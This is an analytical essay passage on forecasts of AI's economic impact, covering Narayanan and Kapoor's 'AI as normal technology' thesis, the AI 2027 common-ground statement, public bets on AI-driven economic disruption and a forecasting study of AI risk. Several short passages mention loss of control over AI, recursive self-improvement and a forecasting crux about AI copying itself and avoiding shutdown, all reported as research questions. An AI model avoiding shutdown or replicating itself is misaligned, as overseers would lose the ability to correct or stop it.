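General-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to go through the whole sequence, and adaptation has been the least predictable part. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices are among the things that slow change. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

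Some of the obstacles reduce AI's benefit to society rather than delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competition in legal services and scientific research can turn AI's productivity gains into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, each side has more to read and neither is closer to winning.

One of their most striking figures gives them only limited support. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The guide also reports that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. The low figure shows that people can ignore a capability they already have access to, but it is poor evidence that such gaps last for decades, because a single product release removed much of the obstacle.

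### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike electricity, which could not explain to factory owners how to rearrange their machines, advanced AI might be able to explain how to reorganise work around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AGI forecasts, describes this possibility as a central point of disagreement. Aschenbrenner thinks that sufficiently capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress adds a feedback loop, in which automating some cognitive work speeds up further adoption. Regulators, liability, the management of organisational change and the need for new infrastructure could still delay adoption, however capable AI became.

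Suppose it takes two years to turn a use of AI into a product, four years for people to learn to use it, and 24 years for organisations and laws to change, for a total of 30 years. If AI made the first two steps ten times faster, the total would still be 24.6 years. If it also made the last step three times faster, the total would fall to 8.6 years. So the dispute is mainly about whether AI can speed up organisational and legal change.

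AI can probably speed up its own adoption in some places. A new firm built around AI has no old routines to replace, though it still needs customers and perhaps a licence. An AI might draft a new regulation in minutes, but that would not persuade a legislature to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents can be drop-in replacements for workers, letting firms skip careful testing and integration. Their view is weakest where a firm could hire an AI much as it hires a person, and strongest where society deliberately keeps people in charge. For example, they do not expect anyone to let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, however capable it is.

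People who think adoption is already fast often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a popular chart of this growth unfairly compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. A year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. They say adoption should be judged by how long people use AI and what they use it for, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. The business surveys of 2026 fit this account so far, though they would also fit the early years of a faster change.

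### Why they reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and in the guide they call it either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This is partly because they reject the idea that biology fixes human ability. People are capable because they use tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and trained people with good tools.

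Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where fast calculation puts AI far ahead of any person. Many tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, the best anyone can do in the long run is call heads every time and be right 60 per cent of the time. They think forecasting elections is somewhat like this, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at it than trained people, especially people who work in teams and use simple computational tools.

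Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had not selected people for forecasting ability, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this assumes the biological view they had rejected. They never claimed that an unaided brain was close to the limit. That answers Alexander's point about evolution but leaves open how much people contribute to a team that uses AI. If the AI does nearly all the work, comparing it with the team hides most of its advantage over unaided people.

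Narayanan and Kapoor are equally doubtful that AI research done by AI would lead to superintelligence. Thorstad argued mainly that ideas get harder to find, whereas they think the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, in collecting real-world data, the cost of computing, and deployment, and that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they hold this view less firmly than their view of diffusion. In May 2025 they wrote that they could be wrong, that self-improvement might bring unbounded speedups in AI methods, and that this could make some of AI's effects arrive abruptly. In a footnote in the guide, they concede that their "whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

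### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In November 2025 the two sides issued a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

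Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". When a machine takes over one task today, the people who did it can usually move to another. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks too, so automation would no longer face the bottlenecks that make it gradual.

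They disagree about whether this will happen soon. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They regard it as a joint property of an AI and its surroundings, and think it would take long experience of the real world to develop. They accept that if strong AGI is in use within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. If it comes gradually, their framework might still help, but they think that process would end further in the future than anyone can usefully foresee.

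The signatories jointly predicted that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in September 2026 therefore don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They had said in advance that such scores would be poor evidence that AI could replace people at work.

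The signatories also jointly predicted that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The second part may already be wrong, if mathematics counts as science and the results in OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts hold up.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop at which some of the signatories looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides have similar expectations for the next few years, so events in those years may do little to show who is right about the longer run.

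### The six criteria applied

*How large a change?* Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which puts them at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, below Karnofsky's. But they go further in the joint statement, saying that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. They mean that machines would do far more cognitive work than people, as they already do with physical work. If people kept doing the same amount of work and machines did nine times as much in addition, machines would do 90 per cent of the total. So they expect plenty of work to remain for people, including controlling AI.

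Such a change need not bring explosive growth. Barak calculates a gain of about 40 per cent from automating all cognitive work. Spread over fifty years, that would add only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, before counting any faster discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement, as with electricity or the internet, and "not a radical break in the arc of human history".

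Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects over decades. Asked by the *AI 2027* team what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will be much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. The firmest long-range forecast in the joint statement is that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That forecast runs to 2075 and does not rule out transformation by 2100.

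*How likely is it ever to happen?* They give no estimate. On what follows the world they describe, they write "We do not know", and compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also distrust such estimates in general. In an earlier essay on AI and human extinction, they called subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", because forecasters had no set of similar past events to count. Their own prediction of slow effects does rest on a set of past events, the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies, but that makes it reliable only if AI belongs in that set.

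*Will the obstacle last?* Most of the obstacles that "AI as normal technology" describes would only delay AI's effects. A few, such as the refusal to let AI experiment on patients, would last because people want them to.

*What happens if the capability arrives?* If that means a system that does well in tests, Narayanan and Kapoor expect little to change for a while. They say that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Carol would also be unmoved by a demonstration, but she expects small effects even in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect radical change if the capability is strong AGI already at work throughout the economy.

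Recursive self-improvement or the early deployment of strong AGI would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable of transforming particular fields. If agents became that capable and the fields were then transformed within two or three years, it would seriously weaken the argument from slow diffusion.

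So whether they are sceptics depends on what they are supposed to be sceptical about.

| Subject of the doubt | Narayanan and Kapoor's position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A change as large as electricity | Expect it, over decades | Hedged optimism |
| A change as large as the industrial revolution by 2035 | Do not expect it | Timing doubt |
| The same change by 2100 | Think AI could automate most cognitive tasks eventually, but give no date or probability | Agnosticism |
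| Superintelligence | Reject it as usually conceived | Scepticism |
| Loss of control over AI | Think people can keep control | Scepticism |
| The need for drastic policy | Prefer ordinary policymaking, done better | Scepticism |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics," they write in the guide, adding that their view could seem sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. They say their expectations about jobs seem to be towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists. Their rejection of the label is fair when applied to their views on AI's economic effects. It fits less well with their views on superintelligence and control, where they deny what the other side asserts.

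### Is "normal" the wrong word?

Critics complain that "normal" can suggest "minor" to readers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to AGI or something very like it, able to substitute for people in much of what they do. If that is right, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it is not obvious what they would do if AI did that work too.

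This may overstate what Narayanan believes, since he and Kapoor expect many jobs to stay beyond AI's reach for half a century. But they accept part of the complaint, saying in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They kept "normal" to mark their disagreement with those who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects instead that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "normal" does not mean predictable either. Cars and social media also had social effects that nobody foresaw, and the number of people who formed attachments to AI companions surprised most observers. They think nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years. This makes their view more reasonable but their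 forecast less certain, because the unforeseen effects might include unexpectedly fast ones.

The guide to "AI as normal technology" reduces the thesis to a chain of causes: AI affects society when people deploy it, and many steps separate a new capability from its effects. The guide calls this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to people who share it. But someone could accept every link in the chain and think that each will take months. Agreeing with the framework therefore does not commit anyone to the forecast of decades, which needs further evidence about how long the steps take.

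### Slow benefits and fast harm

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economics of "AI as normal technology" but not its view of the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He thought much of the evidence fitted a normal technology, but he asked what would follow if AI learned to improve itself, since cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

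Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They still thought widespread, rapid job losses unlikely, including the "white-collar bloodbath" that Amodei had predicted. But they said their argument about misuse is separate, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use AI against a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital takes ten years to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against deliberate harm, and someone can consistently accept their economic forecast and still fear a sudden catastrophe.

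"AI as Normal Technology" recommends responding to misuse by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It proposes rewards for people who report security flaws, better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and help for the schools, hospitals and power grids that lack good defences. It opposes trying to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and the paper estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

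Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the transition will be smooth by default, and they accept that testing models before release could help defenders by giving them more time. This narrows their disagreement with Thompson, because a few months may be enough to repair the most dangerous flaws in critical software. Part of the remaining dispute is about government, because resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American federal government is not known for doing well.

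Also in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had neither checked whether the agents copied existing code nor released what outsiders would need to check for themselves. But they also wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

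Six months earlier they had signed the joint statement, which predicted that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. The change hardly affects their forecast of slow economic effects, which never depended on AI being weak. It matters more for their claim that AI will remain a tool under human control, because people supervise a system less closely when it works alone for long periods than when it waits for their next instruction.

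## Can a bet tell a sceptic from a believer?

Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to classify partly because they give no probabilities. A bet might avoid this problem, since anyone who accepts one commits to a measure, a date and a price. In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, an essayist who finds the excitement about AI disturbing, offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" in the next three years (quoted in the newsletter precariatmusings, 2026, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*).

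DeBoer wanted to avoid arguments about words. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his complaint that terms like AGI have no scientific definition, so people can keep moving the goalposts. DeBoer therefore defined a "normal" economy by 17 statistical conditions and agreed to lose if even one of them failed on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on a site where people bet play money on future events, gives the full list. These are the main ones:

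| Measure | What deBoer needs | Equivalent rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| US output (GDP after inflation) | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | −11.2% to +10.5% |
| Labour productivity outside farming | A rise of no more than 20% over the three years, or 8% in any one year | At most +6.3% |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | −26% to +48% |
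| Unemployment | 18% or lower | |
| Jobs in professional and business services | A fall of no more than 35% | −13.4% |
| Jobs in any single occupational category | A fall of less than 50% | −20.6% |

### What deBoer counted as normal

These limits allow changes that few people would call normal. GDP could grow by 10.5 per cent a year, about five times the usual rate, without exceeding the GDP limit. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI raises output by 32 per cent by 2030, GDP would probably not exceed the limit before the bet ends.

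The productivity cap is tighter than the GDP cap. GDP is roughly hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If productivity rose by the permitted 20 per cent, hours would have to rise by 12.5 per cent for GDP to reach its own limit, which is very unlikely in three years. Automation that brought little growth could also breach the productivity cap. If the economy produced 10 per cent more with 10 per cent fewer hours, productivity would rise by 22 per cent and deBoer would lose.

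Still, 6.3 per cent a year is far above anything in recent experience. Productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* by EIG, an American think tank. DeBoer would win even if AI caused a boom twice as strong.

DeBoer answered this sort of objection in the comments under Kling's essay. Many readers had told him that he was risking nothing because unemployment would never reach 18 per cent. He replied that it had reached 15 per cent only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI (he meant the pandemic), and that he had found it difficult to set limits that such a catastrophe would not break. With a limit of 10 per cent, another pandemic could have cost him $5,000 without showing anything about AI.

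This is a good reason for wide limits on bad news but a much weaker one for wide limits on good news, because wars and pandemics do not usually make an economy far more productive. DeBoer could have made a stronger claim by keeping the 18 per cent limit on unemployment and lowering the productivity cap to 12 per cent over three years. That is 3.8 per cent a year, still well above the rate of the last boom.

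The condition on occupational categories has the opposite fault. deBoer did not say which categories he meant, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into both 23 major groups, the smallest of which has about a million workers, and roughly 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing half its jobs in three years for ordinary reasons, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 2 per cent among 23 groups and 55 per cent among 800 occupations. Traders on Manifold pointed to interpreters and translators as an obvious candidate. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

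One trader complained that the terms could therefore reward the wrong person. If growth fell just short of the limits, deBoer would win, even though such growth would be unprecedented and closer to what Alexander expects. If one small occupation collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy, deBoer would lose despite being right about nearly everything.

### How 17 conditions combine

In February the play-money market gave deBoer a 61 per cent chance of winning. A companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, set a price for each condition. In April the prices ranged from 71 per cent, for the occupational categories, to 92 per cent, for a measure of income inequality and for wages in computing. If the conditions were independent, multiplying the 17 prices would give an 8 per cent chance that all of them held.

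The two figures come from different months, but that explains little of the gap, since Manifold's prices for the individual conditions had been almost the same in early March. The usual explanation is that the conditions are correlated. If AI replaced most office workers, it would probably raise unemployment, shrink professional services and cut wages in computing, so several conditions would fail together. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 12 per cent chance of an upheaval that breaks all 17 conditions, and that otherwise they all hold. Each condition then has an 88 per cent chance of holding, and so does the whole set. If the conditions were independent, each with the same 88 per cent chance, all 17 would hold only 11 per cent of the time.

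However strongly the conditions are correlated, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. By the April prices, deBoer's chances are therefore at most 71 per cent, not far above the 61 per cent he had in February.

But the individual prices may also be wrong. An 89 per cent price for the unemployment condition implies an 11 per cent chance that more than 18 per cent of American workers will be unemployed in early 2029, a higher rate than at any time since the Great Depression. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1 per cent can profit by buying at 89, but must wait almost three years for a 12 per cent gain and may prefer to use the money elsewhere. Multiplying 17 prices together can turn small errors like this into a large one. If 16 of the conditions really had a 99 per cent chance each and the occupational one had a 71 per cent chance, all 17 would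 hold 60 per cent of the time even if they were uncorrelated.

The prices can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, most of deBoer's risk comes from an ambiguous phrase about job categories, and the market's 61 per cent shows very little about what traders expect from AI.

### Why Alexander declined

Alexander replied, as quoted by precariatmusings, that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy so profoundly. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote.

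DeBoer thought this was a retreat. *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, reports that he called it "motte-and-bailey" rhetoric, which means making an extravagant claim and then falling back on a safer one when challenged. That charge would be fair against some people, such as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, if they had asked for longer than their own forecasts allowed. In the same month, Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If he had asked for ten years, deBoer could reasonably have concluded that Suleyman did not believe his own forecast.

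It is less fair to Alexander, whose name is on *AI 2027* but who said when it came out that there was only about a 20 per cent chance of things going that fast. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of these jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is less than ten.

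He starts his reasoning about the gap with the personal computer, which he says came into use in most jobs about 20 years after it became invaluable in them. AI has spread faster so far, and he thinks, like Aschenbrenner, that it could speed up its own adoption. He expects regulation to be the main source of delay.

AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by about 2030 only if AGI arrives early and spreads quickly. If each has a 25 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of both is about 6 per cent. That is too high for deBoer's deadline of February 2029, because AGI that arrived at the end of 2027 and took three years to spread would not be doing half of knowledge work until the end of 2030. If early AGI made fast adoption more likely, raising its chance from 25 to 50 per cent, the chance of both would double to about 12 per cent. Either way, Alexander should not expect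 mass automation by the deadline, so he and deBoer largely agree about the period the bet covers.

In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. GDP then goes "vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. He is therefore a hedged optimist about the size of the change, though he also thinks there is a substantial chance that it will end in disaster.

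Even his counter-offer of 2036 looks early by these numbers. To automate half of knowledge work by then, AGI would have to arrive by about 2034 and spread in less than ten years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is at most about 25 per cent. He should accept an even bet on those terms only if he thinks much smaller effects would break one of the 17 conditions.

The bet's terms don't fit a longer period. Spread over ten years, a 35 per cent rise in GDP is only 3 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent rise in productivity is only 1.8 per cent a year. If deBoer had accepted "the same bet for 2036" without changing the limits, slightly better growth than usual would have been enough for him to lose.

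### Believers on deBoer's side

Kling gave deBoer about a 60 per cent chance of winning, leaving aside the problem with occupational categories. But he said he was "not at all persuaded by skepticism" and that many or all of deBoer's benchmarks would be breached within six or eight years. At even odds, Kling should take deBoer's side, although he expects the economy to stop being normal soon after the bet ends.

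A programmer who commented on deBoer's site took a similar view. He estimated that AI made him 20 to 30 per cent more productive, and his gut feeling was that deBoer would win a three-year bet. But he wrote that "we're all in for a pretty crazy ride" over the next 20 or 30 years.

These people and deBoer make similar forecasts for 2029 for different reasons, just as Anna and Ben did when they gave the same probability for 2035. Kling noticed this himself, and took deBoer's scepticism to be about the long term, which a three-year bet does not cover.

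### What a better bet would need

The bet needs a date for which the two sides give clearly different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic gives a normal economy in 2029 a 95 per cent chance and a believer gives it 85 per cent. If the economy is normal, the odds on the sceptic's view rise by a factor of 1.12 (95/85), and an undecided observer should move from 50 to 53 per cent. If the economy is not normal and AI is the cause, the odds on the believer's view rise by a factor of 3 (15/5), and the same observer should give that view 75 per cent. The result would therefore show almost nothing if deBoer won, though it could be informative if he lost.

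The assumption about what causes the outcome is a second problem. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a real bet. If average US unemployment in 2027 is above 8 per cent, Vasco Grilo, who mostly thinks of AI as normal technology, will donate $2,000 to a cause that David Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause that Grilo chooses. Manheim took the bet partly because he expects AI to advance quickly and partly because he is pessimistic about American economic policy, but he could also win because of an ordinary recession.

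He could even win because AI *disappoints*. Manheim argued that AI companies were holding up the stock market, and that it would crash if they did badly. If the crash caused mass unemployment, a sceptic would lose the bet because they had been right about AI.

One of Kling's readers suggested excluding economic catastrophes that are not mostly due to AI. This helps, but somebody then has to decide what caused a recession, and deBoer had chosen official statistics to avoid such arguments. It may be better to choose a measure that hardly anything except AI could move far enough to settle the bet. Grilo proposed to another forecaster, Thomas Kwa, that they bet on whether the world's energy consumption will rise by more than 25 per cent in a single year before 2035. No recession would cause such a rise, but AI might transform society without energy consumption growing that fast, so the bet would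 test for only one kind of transformation.

The odds matter as much as the measure. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even if their chance of winning is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

At even stakes, accepting deBoer's side shows only that a person gives normality more than a 50 per cent chance. Kling, at 60 per cent, would accept it, and so would somebody who is 99 per cent sure. If deBoer had offered to risk $45,000 to win $5,000, his side would have made sense only to somebody more than 90 per cent sure, and Kling would have had to refuse it.

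Grilo's bet reveals more, because he risked $2,000 to win $1,000 and so must have thought he had at least a two-thirds chance of winning. Manheim said the terms were close to fair on his own views, so he must have put the chance of high unemployment at not much more than one in three. A commenter, Dan Keys, objected to accepting roughly fair bets. He thought people should hold out for terms they consider very profitable, because otherwise outsiders learn less from the odds. If both sides hold out for such terms, the odds they agree on should fall between their two estimates and not close to either.

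### A bet between two economists

The economists Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson made a bet that meets more of these requirements. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (irvingwb, 2021), Gordon thinks the slow growth of recent decades may be a sign that long-term growth is coming to an end.

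The bet's threshold of 1.8 per cent annual growth is close to where they disagree. Syverson (2026) reports that productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s. Over the period of the bet, that rate would raise output per hour by about 16 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent at the threshold rate. DeBoer's productivity condition, by contrast, fails only if productivity rises by more than 20 per cent in three years or more than 8 per cent in one.

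Recent figures favour Brynjolfsson. Productivity rose by 2.7 per cent in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and by the same amount in 2025, according to TBPN Digest. If growth before 2024 averaged exactly 1.8 per cent, he could win with average growth of just under 1.4 per cent for the rest of the decade. In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that the productivity gains from AI were finally visible. But his friend and co-author, geekway, noted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory.

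Economists disagree about whether AI caused the growth in productivity. In March, Imas thought revised data showed signs of gains from AI, and reported in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the economist Jason Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* warned that the growth might come from spending on AI infrastructure instead, and noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm. By the end of July, Fortune (2026) had quoted an economist, Ozkan, who saw no meaningful rise in productivity after allowing for capital investment.

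Ozkan's objection would not affect the bet, because labour productivity includes gains from investment. It grows by roughly

growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

If capital receives a third of income and capital per hour grows by 3 per cent a year, investment alone adds 1 percentage point to labour productivity growth. Brynjolfsson could therefore win the bet because companies bought many machines, even if AI made no one better at their job. Even Gordon accepted that the pandemic would help productivity a little by pushing firms to digitise.

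The bet is a good test of whether productivity growth has recovered, but not of whether AI is transforming the economy. Productivity grew faster than the bet's 1.8 per cent a year in the last boom, so a sceptic about transformation could still take Brynjolfsson's side.

### Why few people make long bets

A bet that would separate Alexander from a sceptic about transformation should probably run into the 2040s, and people seldom agree to wait that long. When Alexander published his forecasts, one reader tried to arrange a bet on them. He said that 2027, 2029 or 2030 would all do as an end date, but that a very distant year was impractical. Alexander expects little to have happened by 2030.

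Another exchange under Alexander's essay shows why it is hard to shorten a long bet: someone could lose the short version and still be exactly right about the longer period. A reader reasoned that if AI replaces half of all jobs over ten years, it replaces 5 per cent a year, so a bet on a fall of 5 per cent by the end of 2027 ought to be fair. But adoption may speed up. If the share of jobs replaced doubles every year and reaches 50 per cent in the tenth, it is only 0.4 per cent in the third, compared with 15 per cent at a steady pace.

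Each side also gives up the return on whatever money it sets aside while it waits. At 5 per cent interest, $5,000 grows to over $8,000 in ten years. The loser may refuse to pay, or the government may stop publishing the statistic, a possibility that Grilo and Manheim discussed only after making their bet.

Believers have further reasons to hesitate. If AI makes everyone rich, $5,000 may be worth little to the winner, and if it kills everyone, nobody can collect. They can also back their view by investing. One of Kling's readers observed that if Alexander owns shares, a boom that won him the bet would also raise their value by far more than $5,000. Kwa considered Grilo's energy bet favourable on his own estimates but did not take it, partly because he thought financial markets would offer better odds on such an unlikely outcome. Refusing to bet is therefore weak evidence that a person doubts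 their own forecast.

People who bet publicly mainly stake their reputation, so the amount of money hardly matters. One of deBoer's readers said he did not care whether deBoer and Alexander put up any money. He wanted them to write down exactly what they expected, so that he could check later who had been right. Alexander's list of dates and probabilities provides much of that record without a bet, and it covers the 2040s, when his forecasts and deBoer's would finally diverge.

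## What do people called sceptics forecast?

Surveys can ask about dates too distant for a bet, such as the 2040s, because respondents don't have to wait for the outcome. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise than a survey. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and asked them to work out why they disagreed.

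In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. The 11 "sceptics" were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute chose both groups for their opinions, so the study can't show how common either opinion is.

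The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
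| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly converged. At the end, the concerned participants still thought a catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did, and many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments were not the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. One reader noticed, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

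### Later and more safely

The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive, and thought it slightly more likely by 2100 than the concerned participants did. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' doubts were about catastrophe this century rather than AI's abilities.

They also expected a very long interval between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Some thought people would still have to do a "long tail" of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others pointed out that physical skills tend to be harder for machines than intellectual ones, and that AI would need physical skills to gain power over resources. Useful training data might also run out, or people might decide not to deploy AI widely. These are mostly reasons for delay, but the sceptics also gave more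 weight to safe outcomes, such as AI remaining a tool like the internet, or people and other AIs keeping it under control.

The sceptics spread their 30 per cent chance of severe harm fairly evenly over 1,000 years. If they had spread it perfectly evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. Timing alone accounts for the difference between 30 and 2.3 per cent. The 2.3 per cent is far higher than their 0.12 per cent forecast of existential catastrophe before 2100, mainly because severe harm includes less extreme outcomes, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics still considered their own low forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high.

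None of these questions is about a change as large as the industrial revolution. Powerful AI might arrive without causing such a change, and the change could happen centuries before AI displaced people as the main force in the world. So neither the sceptics' 90 per cent for powerful AI nor their median of 2450 for displacement shows whether they expect a change that large.

### Why neither side moved

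The participants searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration would persuade the sceptics, whom theoretical arguments had not persuaded. The concerned participants would worry less if no such abilities appeared despite years of progress. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

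The near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux, although people often argue about them. Someone could lose a bet like deBoer's and still have little reason to change their forecast of catastrophe. By contrast, both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

The dispute came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals when people reached new continents. The concerned participants also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

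Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that anybody who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade people selected for their accuracy, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. His reply has some force, but the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that tournaments could settle within a few years. The institute leaves open how much success in forecasting 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

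### Is a median date of 2050 sceptical?

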